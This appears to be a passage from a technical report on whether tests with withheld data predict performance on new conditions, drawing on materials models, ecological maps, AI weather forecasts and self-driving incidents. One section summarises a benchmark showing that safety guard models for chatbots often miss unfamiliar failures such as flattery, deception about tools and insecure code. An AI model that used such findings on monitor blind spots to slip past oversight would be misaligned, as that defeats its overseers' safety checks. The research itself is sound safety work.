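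A tester can remove near-copies by withholding a broader group, and this can change which model performs best. *Filter-Coupled Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression for S–N Curve Prediction* gives an example with reinforced plastics. It tests whether extra measurements, such as stiffness, improve predictions of a material's S–N curve, which shows how many cycles of load the material survives at each level of stress.

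When the test withheld individual curves, the extra measurements appeared to raise R² from 0.56 to 0.61. But the 81 curves came from only 40 materials, so the training data usually included another curve from the same material as the withheld one. When the test withheld all the curves of a material together, R² was 0.49 with the extra measurements and 0.51 without them. Both differences are small, and the first score varied by about 0.09 between random groupings of the same curves. The differences are weak evidence for or against the extra measurements, but they are a good reason not to trust a gain that appears only when the training data includes other curves from the same material.

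For similar reasons, the review *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* recommends withholding an entire family of compositions at once. This keeps closely related compositions out of the training data, but even a broad group can lie well within the range of the data that remain. Li and colleagues withheld every crystal containing any of the 18 elements in the fifth row of the periodic table, such as silver, tin and iodine, and ALIGNN still scored at least 0.95.

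### Inside or outside the training data

Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of "out of distribution". A test group is *statistically* OOD if some property, such as the elements it contains, is distributed differently from the training data. It is *representationally* OOD if its members lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's own description of crystals. All of their withheld groups were OOD in the first sense. To check the second, they used four steps:

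1. They took the list of numbers that describes each crystal. For ALIGNN, these numbers came from inside the trained network. For XGBoost, they were the descriptors it receives as input.
2. They compressed each list to a point on a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. They estimated how densely the training crystals surrounded each withheld crystal on the plane.
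4. They counted a withheld crystal as inside the training region if this density was above a fixed threshold.

The table shows the share of withheld crystals that fell inside.

| Withheld group | Database | Inside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |
| Crystals with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
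| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

Even within one withheld group, scores differed greatly between crystals inside the training region and those outside it. For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 inside and close to 0 outside. For magnesium, scores were much lower for the 24% of crystals outside than for the rest. The withheld element therefore did not reliably predict how difficult a given crystal would be.

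In the second row of the table, 92% of the crystals with five or more elements lay inside the training region, so the test mostly measured interpolation. Earlier researchers had presented good predictions for these crystals, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large neural networks. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Li and colleagues conclude that "most OOD tests reflect interpolation, not true extrapolation".

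That conclusion depends partly on the compression and the density threshold. Compressing hundreds of numbers to two distorts some distances, and a higher threshold would put more crystals outside. Li and colleagues also found that density did not perfectly match the error for individual crystals, although the average error tended to fall as density rose. But the gap in R² for oxygen is so large that a moderately different threshold probably wouldn't remove it.

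### What happens on the difficult groups

Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were among the hardest elements to predict. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, so its R² was negative even though its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the correct values. Suppose three compounds have energies of −3, −2 and −1, and a model predicts −1, 0 and 1. The model ranks the compounds correctly, but its R² is −5. Such a model could still help a chemist decide which compound to make first. A simple correction would fix the values, but calculating it requires some data from the withheld element.

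The ranking of the models also depended on the test. In the symmetry tests, it closely followed the ranking in ordinary tests, with ALIGNN first. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, a random forest (another method built from decision trees) came first or second. But it had the highest error of the five models in ordinary tests on the same database, so a developer who had run only the easy tests would have had no reason to choose it.

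The reversal was even clearer when the amount of training data changed. More data steadily reduced ALIGNN's error on ordinary crystals and on those with five or more elements. But for hydrogen compounds in OQMD, the largest database, the error rose about fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million crystals without hydrogen. Li and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the kinds of crystal it was trained on, but leave the root cause to future work. A developer choosing between the small and large training sets would pick the large one based on the five-element test and the small one based on the hydrogen test, even though both tests withhold a known group.

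### Withholding parts of a map

Ecologists use machine learning to map quantities such as forest biomass, the mass of living plants per hectare. They measure the quantity at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from climate and satellite data, and apply the model everywhere else. Nearby sites tend to be similar, and most randomly chosen test sites may have a close neighbour in the training data.

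*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) recommends *block cross-validation* for such data. In the spatial version, the tester divides the map into blocks and withholds each block in turn. The choice of evaluation method can change the result considerably. In a study of forest biomass in central Africa, cited in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026), R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the method.

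Roberts and colleagues also warn that blocks can make a test too hard. If the only mountains on the map lie in one block, a model tested on that block has to predict for mountains after training only on lowlands. The final model will have trained on the mountains, so the test overstates its error.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, measured how large this effect can be. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, as the truth, so they could calculate a model's actual error over the whole map and compare it with the estimate from each kind of test. They drew 500 training sites at random, in a regular pattern or in clusters, and repeated each version 500 times.

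An ordinary random split estimated the error almost correctly for random and regular sites, but underestimated it for clustered sites. Both spatial methods overestimated the error. The worse of the two left out all training sites within 350 kilometres of each test site. For a test site in the middle of the map, this excluded about a quarter of the whole area, so the model had to predict over distances that would rarely occur in use.

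Wadoux and colleagues conclude that spatial cross-validation should not be used to assess maps. They recommend measuring a new random sample of locations, which gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy no matter how similar neighbouring places are. This works because testers can sample a known area at random, which they can't do with future weather.

### Matching the distance

These two groups disagree partly about what the test should predict. Wadoux and colleagues wanted the average error over a map with sites spread across it. Blocks are more suitable if the model has to work in a region with no sites. Linnenbrink and colleagues treat these as two ends of a continuum and measure where a given task falls between them.

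They measure the distance from each location on the map to the nearest training site, and from each training site to its nearest neighbour. They then compare the two sets of distances using the *Wasserstein distance*. When both sets have the same number of values, this is the average difference after sorting each set and pairing the values in order. Suppose training sites are 5, 10 and 15 kilometres from their nearest neighbours, while the locations to be predicted are 50, 100 and 150 kilometres from the nearest training site. The differences are 45, 90 and 135, so the Wasserstein distance is 90 kilometres. A random split would test the model at much shorter distances than it will face. If the tester instead chose test groups 40, 90 and 140 kilometres from the remaining training sites, the Wasserstein distance would be only 10 kilometres.

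They repeated the Amazon experiment with several arrangements of sites, including one in which the model had to predict for a region with no training sites. Splits that matched the distances gave reliable estimates in all cases except the new region. There, both the matched splits and the blocks underestimated the error, although blocks had overestimated it for a well-covered map.

This resembles the problem of using performance on withheld snow to predict performance in volcanic ash. It can happen even when the tester knows where the model will be used, because the data may contain no group different enough to withhold.

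### Limiting the claim

One response is to stop making a claim about places that are too different from the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's *area of applicability* as the area where, on average, its cross-validation error applies. They base it on a *dissimilarity index*:

DI = (distance to the nearest training point) / (average distance between training points)

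These are distances between values of the model's inputs, such as temperature and rainfall, not between places, so two mountains on different continents can be close together. Inputs that matter more to the model's predictions get more weight.

According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a location lies outside the area if it is more dissimilar than anything observed during cross-validation. Suppose the average distance between training points is 4 and the highest index in cross-validation, which sets the threshold, is 0.5. A new location at a distance of 1 from its nearest training point has an index of 1/4, or 0.25, so the measured error should apply there. At a distance of 3, the index is 0.75, and the tester has no error estimate there.

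Linnenbrink and colleagues found that an easy test, a random split, produced a low error estimate that was valid only in a small area, because its test sites were all close to training sites. Other splits gave higher error estimates that applied to a larger area. Cross-validation estimates were also closer to the true error when the researchers counted only locations inside the area of applicability.

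In effect, the index is a monitor with a threshold set by a pseudo-OOD test. It can identify an unfamiliar location without biomass measurements there, but it doesn't estimate the error outside the area. It can also miss changes that the inputs leave out. If a disease has killed half the trees in a region, the climate data may look ordinary while the model badly overestimates the biomass.

### Failures that a safety classifier has not seen

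Developers of language models use *guard models*, classifiers that judge whether a conversation between a user and a chatbot is unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, examined how well guard models recognise types of failure that were missing from their training. Existing guard models are hard to test this way because they have trained on so much safety data that few known failures are new to them. Developers would also probably add any new type of failure to the next version's training data.

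Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations. They left out seven types of failure, including extreme flattery and deception about the use of software tools, and kept these for testing. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. To check the split, they had another language model search samples of the training data for the withheld types. It usually reported matches in less than 1% of conversations, and most of these matches were wrong. The failures may still have appeared in the pretraining data, as snow does for image models, but Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

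They set each alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would trigger it, then measured *recall*, the share of unsafe conversations caught. A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized language model, caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds in its training data, but its average recall across the benchmark was 39%. Adding two monitors for unfamiliar conversations raised the average to about 45%.

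These averages include the familiar types of failure. For the seven withheld types alone, the paper's results work out to 31% without the monitors and 39% with them. The loss with the restricted training set is therefore larger than the headline figure suggests.

Recall on the seven types ranged from 0% to 83% for the guard model alone. The calculation used earlier for the four weather conditions would give a 95% prediction interval of 31 ± 83 percentage points for an eighth type, which covers every possible value. The benchmark is good evidence that guard models can fail on unfamiliar types, but it can't be used to predict how badly a guard model will do on the next type.

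Scores on familiar failures did not help choose between methods either. Five versions (the guard model alone, a group of five guard models, and three combinations with monitors) all caught between 90% and 91% of the familiar failures, but their averages on the withheld types ranged from 29% to 39%. The familiar scores are so close partly because Feng and colleagues gave the monitors as much weight as they could without lowering recall on familiar failures.

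They also tested whether training a guard model on more types of failure helps it catch a type it wasn't trained on. For each type, they trained one model on the other six and compared it with six models that had each trained on one of those six, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it. The single model did much better on a couple of types, but on most the results were similar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because it could flag only 1% of safe conversations, while the six models could each flag 1% and so up to 6% together. The benefit of more varied training may therefore be larger than it looks.

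### Measuring the distance first

Distance from the training data also explains part of the variation in MOOD. Feng and colleagues plotted a larger guard model's internal representations of the conversations. Conversations with extreme flattery, or with a chatbot trying to control the user, lay close to the familiar ones. Without help from monitors, the Gemma version had caught 50% of the first kind and 83% of the second. Conversations with insecure code or deception about tools lay much further away, and the Gemma version had caught at most 3% of either kind.

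In all three fields, then, the name of a withheld group was a poor guide to how unfamiliar it was to the model. The problem comes from the design and not from anything peculiar to weather. Before calling a group out of distribution, a tester can measure how far it lies from the training data:

1. Describe each input with the numbers the model uses, giving more weight to those that matter most for its predictions.
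2. Measure the distance from each withheld item to the nearest training item.
3. Measure the same distance for ordinary test items.
4. Score the withheld items that are no further away than ordinary ones separately from those that are.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects in 800 snow images that lie as close to the training data as ordinary images do, and 50% in 200 snow images that lie further away. If every image contains the same number of objects, the detector misses 18% overall, which describes neither group. For a new condition far from the training data, 50% is a better first estimate than 18%, but the new images may lie in a different direction and have a quite different miss rate.

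The result also depends on how distance is measured. In the seasonal tests by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, an overall distance gave too much weight to variables that hardly mattered for the task. Feng and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a model's internal representation can discard differences that were irrelevant during training. An image of volcanic ash might then be measured as close to one of an ordinary overcast street. A tester should try several distance measures, including at least one that does not come from the model. The first three steps need no labels, so a developer could apply them to the first images of ash as soon as a car records them.

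## What happened when systems met something new

On most days, the weather breaks a record somewhere on land. Nobody chooses these records in advance, so they offer a partial check on experiments that withhold some kinds of weather from a model's training data. Sun and colleagues withheld strong storms from the weather model FourCastNet. It failed on Category 5 storms when strong storms from every ocean were missing, but did fairly well when only one ocean's were missing. We can therefore use a natural record to check that result only if we know whether similar weather had already occurred elsewhere.

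### Records of heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three neural networks with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The networks were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and FuXi from a team in Shanghai.

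They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any 2020 value beyond these limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is far smaller, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

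Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three networks forecast wind more accurately at nearly all lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time. By this measure, a forecaster who chose a model by its accuracy over all weather would usually have chosen a less accurate one for record weather.

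The networks also forecast too few record-breaking events, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts. A similar cap appeared when Sun and colleagues removed all the strong storms.

But weather that sets a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in a global model's training data, and Zhang and colleagues did not check for this. Some of the records may not have been new to GraphCast even locally, because the version that made the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019. If a cell broke its old record in 2019 and came close to the 2019 value in 2020, the 2020 value still counted as a record.

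### Is an average forecast a fair opponent?

The three networks are *deterministic*, meaning they give one forecast for each place and time. Developers usually train such networks to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting an average.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature in a town is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 39 °C, which is below the record even though there is a one-in-four chance of breaking it. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, the forecast is 3 degrees too low. A system can make this error without failing to extrapolate, and the average error gets larger if a tester keeps only the days with the most extreme outcomes.

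In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore object to comparing these averages with HRES, which calculates one possible course of the weather. They compared ensembles instead. An ensemble consists of many forecasts, called members, that each describe a possible future. If 15 of 50 members exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of breaking it.

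The study tested forecasts of 2022 land temperatures, made 12 hours to five days ahead, from two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and the European centre's physics-based ensemble. It also tested a version of the physics ensemble with a statistical correction based on its past errors. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same grid cell, month and hour.

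One of their measures was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not, so lower is better. The table also shows how often no member of the ensemble forecast a value as high as the new record.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records above every member |
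|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover the different lead times. Both AI ensembles had better Brier scores than the physics ensemble, even after the correction. But the correction lowered the physics ensemble's share of missed records to the level of the AI ensembles without changing any of the physics. Many of those misses therefore came from forecasts that were too cool or too similar to each other, a problem that also affects ordinary weather.

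Wessel and colleagues conclude that at least some of the reported weakness of AI models comes from the choice of comparison. They argue that the deterministic networks forecast so few records because their forecasts shrink towards the average. They also argue that HRES had smaller errors on record days because it is a single physical forecast, which does not shrink in this way.

The example with four temperatures suggests that this second explanation is incomplete. If HRES picked one of the four at random, its forecast on a day that reached 42 °C would be 6, 4, 2 or 0 degrees too low. The average error would be 3 degrees, the same as for a forecast of the average temperature. But its root mean square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, would be about 3.7 degrees, compared with 3 for the average forecast. To do better on record days, HRES needs another advantage, such as a better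 estimate of the starting conditions, a warm bias, or reference data that favor it.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by also comparing HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES was still more accurate. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records because these models train on the same historical data, but the results for 2022 count against that expectation for heat. Engelke, who worked on the Zhang study, also told Carbon Brief that probabilistic models are more likely to capture records (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). According to Physics World, the group is now testing such models.

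### Rankings that change with the reference data

Whether a temperature counts as a record also depends on which estimate the tester uses, such as ERA5 or the *HRES analysis*. The HRES analysis is the European centre's estimate of the current weather, and each HRES forecast starts from it. Using the same historical thresholds, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in 2022 with ERA5 and 795,818 with the HRES analysis. Only 317,268 appeared in both.

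The improvements in the table were measured against the HRES analysis, which the developers of both AI ensembles had used to fine-tune their models. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI ensembles for records three days ahead, but a worse one at some other lead times. Wessel and colleagues then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. However, 50–52% of the station records were above the forecasts of every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

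*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the 2020 comparison by Zhang and colleagues on a coarser grid. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of scoring each model against its own reference, ERA5 for the networks and the HRES analysis for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against each reference in turn. For heat and cold records forecast two days ahead, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES was the most accurate when the reference was the HRES analysis.

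HRES had smaller errors on observed record winds regardless of the reference used. The finding that deterministic networks underestimate record winds is therefore much better supported than the corresponding ranking for temperature.

The same problem could affect tests of road-scene models. If two teams of annotators disagree about which blurred shapes in the fog are pedestrians, the ranking may depend on whose labels the tester uses. Weather researchers can at least use station measurements as a third source.

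### How far beyond the record?

Van Velthoven and colleagues also examined whether AI ensembles lose their advantage when the weather goes well beyond a record. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble for 2022 and measured how far the weather exceeded the record in units of local variability. For example, if a town's June record is 40 °C and its hottest June day varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a temperature of 43 °C exceeds the record by two standard deviations.

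Their historical period ran to 2021, whereas Wessel and colleagues' stopped at 2017. The version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so some of the records in Wessel and colleagues' test were probably not new to the model, even at the same location.

The main score covered only the part of each forecast beyond a set threshold and penalised both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble by 18–34% when the threshold was the old heat record, and by 55–62% when it was two standard deviations higher. At first sight, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the AI models could not forecast far beyond the range of their training data.

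But the growing advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble forecast heat beyond the higher threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. 2022 had only 28 such cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, and several may have belonged to the same heatwave. On these cases, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble. Even when the threshold was the old heat record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record was broken.

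A forecaster could score well on this test by never predicting extreme heat in a year when it hardly occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is different from forecasting something new. The evidence for cold is better. On the 203 cases of cold beyond the same margin, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half the physics ensemble's (0.38 °C versus 0.74 °C).

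On wind, GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, did worse than the physics ensemble at every threshold and lead time. WeatherNext 2 did better than the ensemble at the old wind record but slightly worse ten days ahead at the higher threshold. A test on heat alone would therefore have poorly predicted which models would do well on wind, even though both tests used records from the same year.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

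### Cyclones in the right place with weak winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots (119 km/h), of which 125 formed in 2021–2023 and 53 in 2025. Their test is the closest natural counterpart to the withheld-storm experiment for tropical cyclones.

The 178 storms were selected by strength, with no check on whether any went beyond the training data. Winds of 64 knots are enough for Category 1, and the models had trained on decades of weather that included many such storms, so most of the 178 were probably rare but not new.

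Chalumeau and colleagues scored the predicted location by turning the positions from all the members of an ensemble into a probability map. The score was better when the map gave more probability to the storm's actual position. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, outscored the physics ensemble on about 90% of the 2025 storms, and an operational version of GenCast outscored it on 78%.

These percentages cover only 41 of the 53 storms, because Chalumeau and colleagues included a storm only if at least ten members of every ensemble had located it at five or more lead times. This rule makes it possible to compare positions, but it may exclude the storms that were hardest to forecast. The advantage was also smaller in 2021–2023, when GenCast scored better than the physics ensemble on 68% of the 106 storms that met the rule, and FourCastNet 3, a newer relative of FourCastNet, did so on 58%.

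FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis on average. How accurately a model forecasts a cyclone's path is a poor indicator of whether it can forecast the cyclone's strength, as the withheld-storm experiment also showed.

The weak winds may reflect the training data rather than another ceiling caused by novelty. ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones, so a model that had learned it perfectly would predict weak winds even for a familiar storm. Both models had trained on ERA5 before their developers fine-tuned them on the HRES analysis, and their storms still resembled those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the earlier training still influences the models, though their comparison does not establish the cause.

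The models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure fairly well. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the HRES analysis. But the models' storms had winds that were too weak and lowest pressures that were too high, and checking the relationship alone would not have revealed this error.

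### Dubai's rain in April 2024

Only one of these weather studies searched the training data for similar events elsewhere. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analysed the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. According to ERA5, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours across a 100 by 100 km square around the city. The highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

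GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead, far above the local maximum in its training data. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, so neither model was capped at 33 mm.

The researchers then looked for similar storms between 20 and 50 degrees north. They found many cyclones outside the tropics with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The storm was therefore new for Dubai, though similar ones had occurred elsewhere. The researchers call learning from similar events in other regions *translocation*, as opposed to *extrapolation* from weaker events.

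Their evidence for translocation in GraphCast is indirect. The decisive test, retraining the model without the distant storms, would have taken too much computation. Instead, they measured how strongly GraphCast's forecast for Dubai responded to small changes in the weather elsewhere, and found that it responded to changes from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This shows which current weather affects the forecast, but not which past storms the model learned from. A network that uses the same weights at every location can learn from storms in Florida without using Florida's weather to forecast rain in Dubai. The many similar storms in the training data are better support for their explanation.

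The Dubai storm also shows why a monitor that compares each variable only with its own past range can miss novelty. The humidity and the northward wind near Dubai were both unusually high, but each was within its local range in the training data. Their combination had never occurred there, and it carried far more moisture north than any earlier storm.

### Mistaking rare for new

Sun and colleagues tested GraphCast on heavy rain within the range of its training data, using the five wettest comparable storms from 2020–2023 in the same range of latitudes. Each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, less than the 126 mm maximum in the training data, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Its forecast for Dubai, where the rain was locally unprecedented, had been much closer to the correct amount.

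A low forecast for an extreme event is therefore weak evidence that novelty caused the error. Models have few examples of rare events to learn from, and forecasts tend to smooth out small, intense features. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from 25 to 44 mm when the lead time fell from five days to one, although the event was equally new in both cases. Sun and colleagues attribute most of FuXi's underestimate to smoothing.

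Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, found a related problem with heatwaves that were rare but not new. They trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from a simplified climate simulation, then used it to simulate 50,000 summers. The model misjudged how often heatwaves of a given strength occur, even those that return every few decades. A heatwave with a 20-year return period would be expected about five times in the training data.

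Although the same AI model predicted levels wrongly, it could still rank simulations by how likely they were to develop into a strong heatwave. Lancelin and colleagues used its rankings to decide which runs of the physics-based simulation to continue. With this selection, 400 parallel runs gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years.

Nobody checked whether the events in the record and cyclone studies had a precedent anywhere in the world, and the Dubai storm did have one. So there has not yet been a natural test of the finding that FourCastNet fails on storms without precedent in any ocean. The Dubai forecast fits the experiment's more encouraging result, which was for storms that are new only to their region.

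### Cameras in fog and sun glare

Driverless and partly automated cars provide a different kind of evidence, because they operate on public roads and regulators investigate some of their crashes. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving because of four crashes in reduced visibility. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention.

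In March 2026, the regulator upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step that can lead to a recall. Its file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* adds that officials were examining six more crashes that were possibly connected.

The suspected defect is in what this report calls a monitor. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and its software is supposed to detect when their images are no longer clear enough and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this detection fails in poor visibility, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives sun glare and fog as examples. The investigation was still open at that stage, so the defect remained an allegation.

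Withholding fog could have exposed this type of failure. The tester would fit the monitor without foggy drives, then run it with the driving system in fog and count how often the driving system made a serious mistake and the monitor gave no warning. Testing the driving system alone would not be enough, because the alleged fault is the missing warning.

Carscoops reports that the engineering analysis will examine whether the system can alert drivers early enough for them to react. At 108 km/h, a car travels 90 metres during a three-second delay. An AUROC calculated from separate images cannot measure whether a warning comes in time. A tester would need recordings of whole drives, such as those Kaur and colleagues generated with gradually thickening fog.

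Sun glare is easier to overlook because it can occur under a clear sky. A dataset that sorts images only into clear, rainy, foggy and snowy would put glare among the normal training images. A developer who withheld the rainy, foggy and snowy images could still have left glare out of the test.

Fog and glare are not real novelties, however, because carmakers have always known about both. An ordinary test with foggy and sunlit drives could have exposed the problem without withholding anything from training. If the regulator's suspicion is correct, the crashes are evidence of inadequate testing or a failure to act on the results. They do not show whether scores in fog withheld from training predict performance in a condition that nobody foresaw.

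### Flooded roads and dark traffic lights

Driverless taxis have also had incidents on flooded roads. Withholding rainy drives may not be a suitable test for this, because rain and flooding are different problems. Most rainy roads are only wet, and a street can stay flooded for hours after the sky clears. A weather label would then put images of the flooded street among the clear ones.

Flooding can also change the correct answer. The 19 Cityscapes classes do not include water, so an annotator might label a flooded street as road. A model that matched this label could get a perfect mean IoU on that street while the car drove into water too deep for it. Muddy water ten centimetres deep can look the same to a camera above the surface as water a metre deep.

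A hold-out test could expose this failure only if the tester withheld flooded streets specifically and scored the decision to stop. That requires recordings of floods, which are much rarer than recordings of rain. Simulation could supply more examples, but someone would first have to think of deep water as a separate condition.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis stalled in the streets. A test based on withheld weather conditions could not have predicted this, because the weather was not the problem. When a traffic light goes dark, cars should cross the junction differently, but only a few pixels in the image change. A road-scene model can still correctly label the object as a traffic light, and a monitor for snow or fog has nothing to detect.

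A developer could withhold images of unlit traffic lights from training and then test what a car does at one. But a power cut affects many junctions at once, which can create a problem that no test of a single car would reveal. Suppose unsure cars stop and ask a human operator for help, and the operators can answer 40 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute, even though every car behaves exactly as it did in the test.

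A blackout is therefore much more novel for the whole service than for its cameras. Finding this type of failure requires testing the whole fleet, along with the operators and the traffic that builds up behind stopped cars.

### What crash reports can't show

These incidents show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are, because the sample is selected. A crash can lead to a report and an investigation, while a car that drives safely through fog leaves no public record. Tesla may also be under-reporting crashes of the type that NHTSA is investigating, according to Electrek.

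Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven with the system switched on in poor visibility. The number of vehicles in the Tesla investigation, 3.2 million, can't replace that distance, because it is unclear how many of their drivers use the system in fog. The rate would be a thousand times higher if the nine crashes occurred over 1 million kilometres of such driving than if they occurred over 1 billion.

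Even if the distance were known exactly, the crash rate would be uncertain. If crashes occur independently, nine observed crashes are compatible with an expected number from about 4 to 17, at 95% confidence. Comparing two versions of the software would be even harder, since each version would account for only some of the nine.

Checking whether a pseudo-OOD test predicted an incident also requires a score from before the incident, on conditions withheld from training. Companies usually don't publish these scores or the distance driven in each condition. Without both, outsiders can't tell whether a low score in withheld fog warned of the crashes, or whether the version with the best score later had the fewest crashes.
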